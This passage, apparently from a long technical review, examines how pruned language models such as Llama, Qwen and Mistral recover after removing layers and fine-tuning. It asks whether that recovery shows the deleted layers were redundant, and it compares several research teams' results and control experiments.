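The two results are compatible if LoRA needs larger or more updates than Lu and colleagues gave it. One matrix in each LoRA pair starts at zero, so the model begins as the unhealed pruned model and stays close to that state if the updates are small or few. Lu and colleagues used a learning rate (which controls the size of each update) of 0.00001 for both LoRA and partial-layer fine-tuning. Shrestha and colleagues used 0.0002 for QLoRA, 20 times as high, and processed eight examples per update instead of 64, which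 gives roughly eight times as many updates for the same data. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than direct training of the original weights, so using the same low rate for both probably put LoRA at a disadvantage.

Results for the same Llama model support this explanation. Lu and colleagues' model, pruned by Block Influence, scored 24.2% on MMLU after LoRA healing on Alpaca-cleaned. Shrestha and colleagues also removed a quarter of Llama's layers by Block Influence, but healed the model with QLoRA on the unpruned model's answers to the Alpaca prompts. Their model scored 65.7%, the same as partial-layer fine-tuning after reverse-order pruning. Evidently, training a small number of added weights can be enough to restore the MMLU score. However, the answers in the training data differed, and the two teams may have deleted different layers because they calculated Block Influence on different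 texts.

The evidence that QLoRA matches full fine-tuning is also narrow, since it comes from one pruned model and one test. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge that full fine-tuning might still do better with more training.

### Practising on the test can make healing worse

In another comparison, Lu and colleagues changed only the data. They kept the same pruned model, the Llama with eight layers removed in reverse order, and the same training method, partial-layer fine-tuning.

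| Healing data | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly-15k, general instructions | 67.5% | 55.4% | 74.2% | 59.8% |
| Alpaca-cleaned, general instructions | 65.7% | 53.2% | 72.6% | 58.1% |
| MMLU training questions | 58.9% | 27.1% | 34.3% | 41.7% |

Fine-tuning on Dolly-15k brought the MMLU score to within half a point of the intact model's. Training on MMLU's own questions gave the worst MMLU score of the three and left HellaSwag accuracy close to chance, probably because MMLU answers are only letters, so the model gets little practice in predicting ordinary text. The damaged layers may need that practice even to answer by letter, but a model can also overfit to such a narrow task.

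Healing in stages did not reliably help either. Lu and colleagues tried deleting one layer, healing the model, and repeating until eight were gone. When they chose layers by Taylor score, this raised the final MMLU score from 28.6% to 45.8% with LoRA but lowered it from 62.8% to 26.1% with partial-layer fine-tuning. They attribute the drop to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases earlier abilities. Another possibility is that rescoring the layers after each round changed which ones were deleted, and these might include layers that the previous round had just trained.

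### Answers written by the unpruned model

Shrestha and colleagues threw away the answers in their healing datasets and had the unpruned model write new ones. They then trained the pruned model on these self-generated responses (SGR). The training loss is the usual one for predicting the next token. If the unpruned model samples its responses from its ordinary next-token probabilities p, and the pruned model's probabilities are q, the expected loss is

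expected loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p), the entropy of p, measures how unpredictable the unpruned model's own text is. Training the pruned model cannot change H(p), so it can lower the loss only by bringing q closer to p. If the training answers come from another author, training has to both repair the damage from pruning and teach the model an unfamiliar style.

In their main experiments, Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from each of four models. The healing data came from either Alpaca-cleaned or about 90,000 examples in Dolci, a collection released by the Olmo 3 language-model project. The table shows retention after Block Influence pruning and healing on self-generated answers to Dolci prompts. The multiple-choice column averages seven tests, and the written-answer column averages the four tests to its right.

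| Model | Multiple choice | Written answers | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90% | 63% | 76% | 63% | 39% | 75% |
| Gemma2-2B-It | 86% | 46% | 26% | 39% | 30% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 82% | 42% | 40% | 51% | 72% | 7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 81% | 47% | 33% | 28% | 40% | 86% |

All four models regained more of their multiple-choice performance than of their performance on written answers. The size of the gap is less certain because guessing earns points on all seven multiple-choice tests. Subtracting the chance level from Llama's scores before and after pruning lowers its average multiple-choice retention from 90% to about 76%. Much of that drop comes from OpenBookQA, where the healed model scores 26% on four-option questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Without that test, the corrected average is 86%. Llama's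 GSM8K retention of 76% is therefore closer to its multiple-choice retention than the usual comparison of 90% with 63% suggests, but its code writing remains far behind.

Healing also did not restore every multiple-choice ability. The healed Qwen model scored 40.4% on MMLU, down from about 74% originally. It retained 31% of its original margin above chance, no more than the 33% it retained on GSM8K. Gromov and colleagues had already found that an earlier Qwen model lost all measurable MMLU ability when they removed a fifth of its layers.

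High retention can also reflect a low starting score. After healing, Mistral kept 72% of its score on the Python test MBPP+, but it solved only 9% of the problems, compared with about 13% for the intact model.

Shrestha and colleagues report that replacing the Alpaca answers with self-generated ones raised Llama's multiple-choice retention by 25.9 percentage points, to 91.4%. The baseline is identical to Lu and colleagues' LoRA result, which used a low learning rate, so much of the gain may come from the training settings. The Dolci comparison is fairer because it used QLoRA for both sets of answers. There, self-generated answers raised multiple-choice retention only from 88% to 90%, but raised retention on written answers from 32% to 63%.

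More than half of this second gain comes from XSUM, where retention rose from 7% to 75%. The 7% corresponds to a score of 0.014 out of 1, so low that most responses probably contained no usable summary. On the other three tests, average retention rose from 41% to 59%. Self-generated answers clearly helped with maths and code, but the four-test average overstates the improvement there.

### Choosing other layers, or fewer of them

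Healing cannot make up for a poor choice of layers to remove. Shrestha and colleagues used three methods to choose seven layers to remove from Qwen, then healed each pruned model in the same way on self-generated Dolci answers. After healing, Qwen kept 15% of its GSM8K score with reverse-order pruning, 33% with Block Influence and 58% with a greedy search. The greedy search had no such advantage on Llama or Mistral.

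Lu and colleagues' recommendation to prune layers in reverse order is also less convincing for written answers. On Llama, Shrestha and colleagues found that reverse order and Block Influence each retained about 90% of multiple-choice performance, but on GSM8K reverse order retained only 63%, compared with 76% for Block Influence.

Removing fewer layers leaves less to repair. The next table shows Llama's retention after Block Influence pruning and healing, and its text generation speed relative to the intact model.

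| Layers removed | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSUM | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | 81% | 73% | 98% | – |
| 3 | 93% | 76% | 56% | 96% | 1.13 times |
| 6 | 82% | 66% | 53% | 79% | 1.23 times |
| 8 | 76% | 63% | 39% | 75% | 1.30 times |

With two layers removed, the healed model had still lost more than a quarter of its MBPP+ score. Removing three layers made it 13% faster and cut its MBPP+ score by nearly half, but it kept most of its ability to solve maths problems and summarise. The right number of layers to delete therefore depends on the intended use.

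### Sums and brackets after healing

Shrestha and colleagues also repeated their test of one-digit answers on models with a quarter of the layers removed. Before healing, average accuracy across three model families was 29%. Training on self-generated responses recovered part of the loss, but all three still scored below their intact versions. Llama came closest, at about 50% compared with 60% before pruning. Each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so Llama's remaining gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

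They describe this remaining gap as a lower bound on the error that pruning causes, since a word problem combines arithmetic with other steps. The comparison is too loose to support that, because the model can write down intermediate results only on GSM8K. The healed Llama scored 60% on GSM8K, higher than on the supposedly simpler sums.

For code, the argument is sounder, because a program that Python cannot parse scores zero. After healing, the models still left brackets unbalanced and used undefined variables. These errors were more common on MBPP+, where the prompt describes the task in words, than on HumanEval+, where the prompt includes the first line of the function. Qwen's HumanEval+ programs were more often valid, but far fewer gave the right results. Fixing the syntax would therefore recover only some of the lost performance.

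### Full fine-tuning on GSM8K

General instruction data might contain too little practice in solving word problems. To test this, Shrestha and colleagues trained pruned models on GSM8K, updating every weight. The unpruned version of each model wrote eight solutions to every problem in the GSM8K training set. They held out a tenth of these solutions for validation and trained the pruned model on the remaining 53,806 for two passes. They had removed eight layers each from Llama and Mistral by cosine similarity, and seven from Qwen by a greedy search that also used GSM8K training problems.

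The table compares these results with those from QLoRA healing on self-generated Dolci answers. The Dolci results use Block Influence pruning for Llama and Mistral and greedy search for Qwen.

| Model | Intact | Pruned, before healing | After QLoRA on general data | After full fine-tuning on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79.3% | 0.9% | 60.1% | 51.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.4% | 2.1% | 51.9% | 65.2% |
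| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 46.1% | – | 18.2% | 11.3% |

Llama and Qwen, which could solve almost no problems before training on GSM8K, recovered a great deal after it. But none of the three models came close to its original score, so Shrestha and colleagues conclude that neither QLoRA nor unsuitable data can fully explain the gap.

They call this a favourable setting, but for Llama and Mistral it gave worse results than QLoRA on general data, so it isn't an upper limit on how much these models could recover. The selected layers may have differed slightly between the two experiments. The GSM8K data was also much less varied, with eight solutions to each of a few thousand similar problems. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, too, training on general instructions healed the model better than training on MMLU questions.

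The quality of the solutions may matter too. Shrestha and colleagues generated 59,784 examples, which is exactly eight solutions for each of GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, so they seem to have kept the wrong solutions along with the right ones. If the intact Mistral does about as well on training problems as on test problems, more than half of its solutions ended in a wrong answer. Qwen, the best of the three models at solving these problems, also recovered the largest share of its score. Training only on solutions with the correct answer would show how much of the shortfall comes from the data.

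Harder problems may need more than this. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned pruned reasoning models on 1,000 or 10,000 worked solutions, but the models did not regain the benefit of longer thinking. Those runs used far fewer examples than the GSM8K experiment, although the solutions were much longer and the models had lost only one to three layers.

### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning avoids training the model to imitate wrong solutions. Shrestha and colleagues used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the pruned model writes its own solutions and software checks the final answers. Training then makes the model more likely to write solutions like the correct ones, so it learns nothing from problems it never solves.

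RLVR on GSM8K further improved Qwen and Mistral models that had been pruned of seven layers by Block Influence and then healed with SGR. Qwen's retention on GSM8K rose from 33% to 42%, and Mistral's from 40% to 61%. Mistral's best accuracy, 28.5%, is about two and a half times what it reached with full fine-tuning on GSM8K. Its accuracy under RLVR stayed near that best level for the first 1,500 training steps and then declined sharply, so a longer run would not necessarily have restored more.

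Shrestha and colleagues describe the additional recovery as limited. That is fair for Qwen, but Mistral gained about ten points on the 18.2% it had scored after SGR healing, an increase of more than half. They applied reinforcement learning to a Qwen model that started at 29%, rather than the one that had reached 65% after full fine-tuning, so the best combination of methods remains untested. They also did not give the unpruned models the same reinforcement learning. If it would have improved them too, the retention figures overstate how much of the original gap it closed.

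### Half the layers and 94 billion tokens

All these runs are tiny compared with the models' original training. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth received far more training after pruning than these runs provided. Its developers removed 16 consecutive layers from the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the block whose removal reduced accuracy the least. They then trained the shortened model by distillation, in which it learns to match the unpruned model's probabilities for every possible next token. These probabilities give it more information per token than a sampled response does.

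The published model had not yet learned to follow instructions, so Shrestha and colleagues healed it further on self-generated Dolci responses before testing it. It scored 23.9% on GSM8K and 15.3% on MBPP+, which they report as retention of 49.2% and 34.3%.

The GSM8K figure uses a different baseline from the paper's other experiments. A retention of 49.2% implies that the unpruned model scored about 48.6%, which is probably the score of the original Llama-3.1-8B before instruction training. Measured against the 79.3% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the baseline for the other Llama results, retention would be only 30%. The lower baseline is reasonable for a model pruned from the original version, but it means the 49% can't be compared directly with the 76% that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept after losing eight layers.

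On the one-digit sums, the unpruned Llama-3.1-8B scored 58% and the pruned model 13%, compared with 10% for random guessing. Shrestha and colleagues report that neither the distillation nor the additional healing restored this ability.

Minitron is only loosely comparable to the smaller healing runs. It lost twice as large a share of its layers, and its developers used different data and a different method to choose which layers to remove. Shrestha and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as only suggestive. They also note that the developers reported stronger results after further training, which included supervised fine-tuning on maths and code, instruction tuning and training on preferences between answers. The published model predates that training. Its low scores show that this amount of distillation was not enough by itself, but they do not rule out recovery with better data and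 more training.

Even the 94 billion tokens used for distillation are only about 0.6% of the more than 15 trillion used to train the original model, Llama-3.1-8B. The distilled network has half as many layers as the original.

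## Does recovery show that the removed layers were redundant?

When healing brings a pruned model's score back, it is natural to conclude that the deleted layers did not matter much. The argument goes like this:

1. Healing is too brief to teach a model much that it did not already know.
2. After healing, the shortened model scores about as well as the original.
3. The remaining layers must therefore have held nearly everything the test requires, and the deleted layers held little of it.

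People often make the same inference about neural networks in general. *Lost in Pruning* (2021) describes the usual view that successful pruning means removing redundant parameters. It then examines how pruning and retraining change the function a network computes, since two networks can have the same accuracy and still behave differently.

A full recovery shows that the deleted layers are replaceable after training. Step 3 is the stronger claim that they did little in the intact model, and it depends heavily on step 1.

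### Two cuts through Llama-2-70B

The best evidence for the argument comes from an experiment by Gromov and colleagues, who shortened Llama-2-70B in two ways. In one version they removed the block of layers with the smallest angular distance, and in the other they removed the deepest layers except the last.

Before healing, the MMLU and BoolQ scores of the models pruned in reverse order fell quickly towards chance as more layers were removed, and their loss on C4 web text rose steeply after even a small cut. After healing, the two methods differed little. Their loss curves almost coincided, with slightly lower loss for the similarity-based models throughout. Those models also scored slightly higher on the two question-answering tests until scores collapsed, although the collapse perhaps came a little later with reverse-order pruning.

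Gromov and colleagues call this strong evidence that healing repairs damage "at the pruning interface" and does not add knowledge. This reading makes sense because reverse-order pruning connects the last layer directly to a much earlier one, so the last layer receives vectors unlike those it was trained on. Choosing by similarity largely avoids this, because it selects a block whose output resembles its input. If a little training on web text removes most of the gap between the two methods, the gap probably came from the last layer's mismatched input.

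But this explains the difference between the two pruned models, not what the deleted layers did. The smallest angular distances were mostly among the deep layers, so the two methods probably deleted many of the same ones. Suppose one removed layers 48 to 79 and the other removed layers 44 to 75. Similar scores after healing would then show that it hardly matters whether a model keeps layers 44 to 47 or layers 76 to 79. They would provide no evidence about the 28 layers that both models lack.

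Healing could change the MLP layers throughout the shortened model, not just those next to the cut, so any of them could have learned to do part of what the deleted layers had done. Even so, the healed models' loss rose with every block removed, so the deleted layers had evidently contributed something to predicting text that healing did not restore.

### Repair, takeover or practice

There are at least three ways in which healing could raise a pruned model's score.

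Fine-tuning could restore performance by adapting the layer that follows the cut. If the deleted layers mainly converted the vector into the form that this layer was trained to take as input, the layer can learn to use the earlier form instead, and the remaining layers do not have to reproduce what the deleted ones did.

The remaining layers could also take over the lost function. If the deleted layers multiplied two numbers, changing the form of the vector would not help, and some remaining layer would have to learn to multiply. The score could then recover even if the deleted layers had been essential in the intact model.

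Finally, healing could train the model for the test. Training on worked maths problems can teach a model how solutions usually look and which operations are common, even if it does not restore whatever the original model used to solve such problems.

Repair and takeover are harder to separate than they sound. Gromov and colleagues suggest improving healing with an extra training loss that penalises the mismatch directly. If the deleted block runs from layer ℓ to layer ℓ+n−1, the loss is

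L = ‖ x_intact(ℓ+n) − x_pruned(ℓ) ‖²

Here x_intact(ℓ+n) is the vector that the first layer after the cut received in the intact model, and x_pruned(ℓ) is the one it receives in the pruned model. To bring this loss to zero, the layers before the cut would have to produce the deleted layers' output as well as their own, so a perfect repair of this kind would be a takeover. A repair in the narrower sense changes only how the later layers use what they receive.

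The explanations make different predictions for several control experiments:

| Control | Repair at the cut | Takeover by other layers | Practice for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train only the weights next to the cut | most of the score returns | little returns | similar tests improve |
| Fine-tune the unpruned model in the same way | little change | little change | score rises, if it has room to |
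| Train a same-size model from random weights on the healing data | very low score | very low score | good score on similar tests |
| Plot recovery against training tokens | fast, then flat | usually slower, and still rising with more data | fast, but only on similar tests |
| Test abilities absent from the healing data | they recover too | they mostly stay lost | they stay lost |

All three processes can happen in the same healing run, so a control may show how much each contributes without ruling any of them out.

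### Training only the output matrix

Lu and colleagues came close to running the first control. They cut the last eight layers from three 32-layer models, so the output matrix came directly after the cut. In one version of the experiment, they trained only that matrix.

| Model | Intact | Healed, output matrix only | Share of lead over guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0% | 56.0% | 78% |
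| Vicuna-7B | 54.8% | 49.5% | 77% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 59.7% | 52.6% | 75% |

The scores are averages over eight multiple-choice tests, on which guessing would earn about 31%. The last column is calculated from them.

An output matrix can only take weighted sums of the numbers in the vector at each position. It cannot multiply two of those numbers together or move information between positions. Most of the information that these tests require must therefore have been present after layer 24, in a form that a retrained output matrix could use. This is better evidence for repair at the cut than the comparison on Llama-2-70B, because an output matrix can take over so little of the removed layers' computation.

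Lu and colleagues do not report these models' scores before healing, so some of the performance may have survived the deletion without it. Every test also supplied the candidate answers. A model might need the last eight layers to write out a solution even if an earlier vector is enough to choose between four options.

Their healing data was a set of general instructions, mainly in English, so the models cannot have learned Chinese law or history from it. Yet on the Chinese test CMMLU, Llama scored 54.4% after training of only the output matrix, compared with 55.5% when intact, and Qwen1.5 scored 72.8% both times. That knowledge must therefore have been in the first 24 layers all along, so step 3 of the argument holds up well for this kind of question.

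### Fine-tuning the unpruned model

Practice during fine-tuning also explains little of these results, because the same kind of fine-tuning barely changed the unpruned Llama's average. The largest gains on individual tests were about 1.5 points, and its MMLU score did not improve.

But this control can miss some effects of practice. An intact model already answers multiple-choice questions with a letter, so it gains nothing from examples of that format, while a pruned model that no longer does this may gain a lot. The problem is worse with self-generated responses. The intact model already assigns the right probabilities to its own ordinary output, so on average it learns nothing from training on that text, even if the pruned model learns a lot from it.

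Testing a different ability avoids this difficulty. Shrestha and colleagues fully fine-tuned pruned models on GSM8K problems, then tested them only on GSM8K. If they had also tested programming and found that it improved, that would point to a general repair. An improvement only in maths would make practice, or a takeover specific to maths, more likely.

### The same size, but other weights

In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) studied pruning methods for image recognition networks. Most of these methods remove channels, which are groups of weights within a layer. As a control for each pruned network, the researchers fully trained a second network with the same structure, starting from random weights.

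The networks trained from scratch usually did at least as well as the pruned and fine-tuned ones. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the intact ResNet-34 network reached 73.3% accuracy. A pruned version reached 72.6% after fine-tuning, while a network of the same shape trained from scratch reached 73.0%. The main exception was on ImageNet, where networks trained from scratch could not match those pruned by a method that removes individual weights.

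If random starting weights do as well as inherited ones, the recovered accuracy shows that a network of that size can learn the task, not that the deleted channels contributed nothing to the larger network. Fine-tuning was also not brief in these experiments, so step 1 of the argument fails. On ImageNet, it took 20 passes over the data, compared with 90 for the original training.

Language models are a different case because healing uses a tiny fraction of the original training. Lu and colleagues estimate that their pruned models needed up to a million times fewer training tokens than training from scratch. A 24-layer model that started from random weights could hardly learn to write a sentence from their healing data, so nearly all of a healed model's ability must come from the weights it inherited from the original model. But this does not show whether recovery is repair or takeover, since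 both start from those weights.

A more informative comparison keeps the trained weights but deletes different layers. Lu and colleagues removed a random quarter of the layers from each of four models and healed them with LoRA. Three averaged between 29% and 31% on the eight tests, no better than guessing. The fourth, Gemma2-2B, averaged 46%, compared with 59% before pruning. This amount of healing evidently cannot make up for the loss of just any layers, which supports step 1.

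Two things weaken this evidence. The random choice may have included some of the earliest layers, which almost every ability depends on. The pruned models were also retrained with the LoRA method at a low learning rate, which failed to restore MMLU scores in models that recovered quite well with a different method. A stronger method might have helped more of the randomly pruned models recover.

### Other neurons can take over

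Takeover is more than a theoretical possibility. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, deliberately removed important parts of small language models and looked at where the lost function reappeared. Their models learned to label names in news text as people, places or organisations. The experiment had four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on the labelling task for three passes over the training sentences.
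2. Rank all neurons by how differently they respond to place names and to other words.
3. Set the weights of the top half to zero.
4. Train the model again on the same task, and repeat the ranking.

In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, this lowered the F1 score for labelling names from 0.937 to 0.034. (F1 is 1 if the model finds every name and labels nothing incorrectly.) The score recovered to 0.915 after two passes over the training data and 0.928 after eight.

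Before retraining, the model was nearly useless without the deleted neurons, and the ranking suggests that others later replaced them. This counts against the conclusion, reached by the reasoning in steps 1 to 3, that the deleted neurons held little. Before pruning, the last layer had the largest share of the neurons that responded strongly to place names, at 22%. After retraining it had 9%, and the fourth of the six layers had the largest share, at 20%. One neuron originally responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After eight passes it responded most strongly to "Maltese" and "Malaysian", with "Bronze" and "Egyptian" close behind.

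Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were "primed" because they already responded to related words, though they are cautious about this link because the measurements vary widely. If the link is real, it considerably weakens step 1, because a short training run can restore a lost function without teaching it from scratch, as long as another part of the model does something similar. Recovery in DistilBERT was fast and then almost flat, but a simple repair would be expected to produce the same pattern, so speed alone cannot distinguish repair from redundancy.

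The ranking measures which neurons respond to place names, not which ones the model uses to label them. Deleting the newly responsive neurons and testing again would test more directly whether they have taken over the labeling.

Their results for another small model, DistilGPT2, show why the unpruned model needs the same training. Its score fell from 0.434 to 0.385 after the deletion, then rose to 0.507 over eight passes. The original model had evidently not finished learning the task, so some of the apparent recovery came from further training. Removing random neurons also did more damage than removing the selected ones, lowering the score from 0.443 to 0.219, so the selected neurons were not the ones the task depended on most.

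These experiments differ from layer pruning in large models in three ways. They removed neurons rather than whole layers, retrained the models on the same task that the test measured, and retrained them for a long time compared with the first round of fine-tuning. They show that a score can recover because the rest of the model has taken over what the removed neurons did, but they do not show how often this happens when a model with billions of parameters trains briefly on general text.

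### A healed model may not return to its old behaviour

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that a healed model may not behave much like the original, although it should if healing only repaired the damage from pruning. The Self-BLEU scores of their 12 pruned reasoning models varied widely at first. After full fine-tuning on worked solutions, all 12 scored between 0.725 and 0.786, compared with about 0.69 for the two intact models.

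After fine-tuning, the models had similar Self-BLEU scores whichever layers they lacked, but all of them scored higher than the original models. Fine-tuning had probably moved them towards the style of its training data rather than back to their earlier behaviour. Self-BLEU measures only repetition of wording, so these scores are little evidence of how the models reason.

One printed example suggests that fine-tuning can restore the style of a solution while making the mathematics worse. On the competition problem where the pruned s1.1-7B had found the prime 17 and then looped, the fine-tuned model wrote an orderly solution without looping. But it stated that 625 leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11 (the remainder is 9), chose 11 as the prime, and gave the answer 5 instead of 110.

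### When the score does not return

A model's failure to recover after healing does not by itself show that the deleted layers were necessary, because it is often doubtful whether the healing was good enough.

Changing the fine-tuning method can reverse the conclusion. After Taylor pruning, for example, LoRA left Llama's MMLU score close to chance, while partial-layer fine-tuning restored most of the original score. Anyone who had tried only LoRA might have concluded that the removed layers were essential for MMLU.

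The training budget also matters. Liu and colleagues trained one of their smaller image networks, VGG-Conv, from scratch twice. In the first run, it received as many passes over the data as the large network had and finished 2.75 points below that network. In the second, they gave it more passes because a smaller network needs less computation per pass, and it finished 0.21 points above the large network. The first result alone would have suggested that the small network lacked the necessary capacity.

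A model can perform well with fewer than 32 layers. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 and solves more GSM8K problems than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32. Llama may do badly when layers are removed because it learned to spread its computation over all 32 and healing did not give it enough opportunity to reorganise.

Shrestha and colleagues say they do not take their experiments to show that recovery is impossible, and they acknowledge that they did not test every recovery method.

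Wang and colleagues likewise say that large-scale retraining might restore the benefit of longer thinking. Their results give some reason to expect further gains, because fine-tuning on 10,000 worked solutions helped more than fine-tuning on 1,000, and the 10,000 were a random sample from a collection of about 220,000. Two amounts of data are too few to show where the improvement would level off.

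Some of Wang and colleagues' failures are still fairly informative. For LoRA, they tried five learning rates and kept the one that scored best on each test. This should have made recovery look better than it was, so a badly chosen learning rate probably doesn't explain the failures with LoRA. The failure of s1.1-7B is more informative. That model had originally learned long reasoning from 1,000 worked solutions, and they used the same 1,000 to heal it. The solutions had been enough to bring out long reasoning in an intact model, but not after they removed one or two layers. Pruning must have damaged something that the solutions had relied on and that training on them could not restore.

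The Qwen3-8B experiment also lacks a control in which the unpruned model is fine-tuned on the same data. With only one layer removed, fine-tuning gave small and inconsistent gains. Qwen3-8B had already been trained extensively in reasoning, and another 10,000 examples from a different source might have lowered even the intact model's scores. Wang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning shifted these models away from what they had learned without repairing much. If so, the poor recovery partly reflects harm from the fine-tuning data.

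Wang and colleagues point out that retraining on the necessary scale would probably require the original training data, which developers rarely release. If only such retraining could make up for a layer's removal, most people who prune a model cannot in practice do without that layer, even if a shorter network could in principle learn to.
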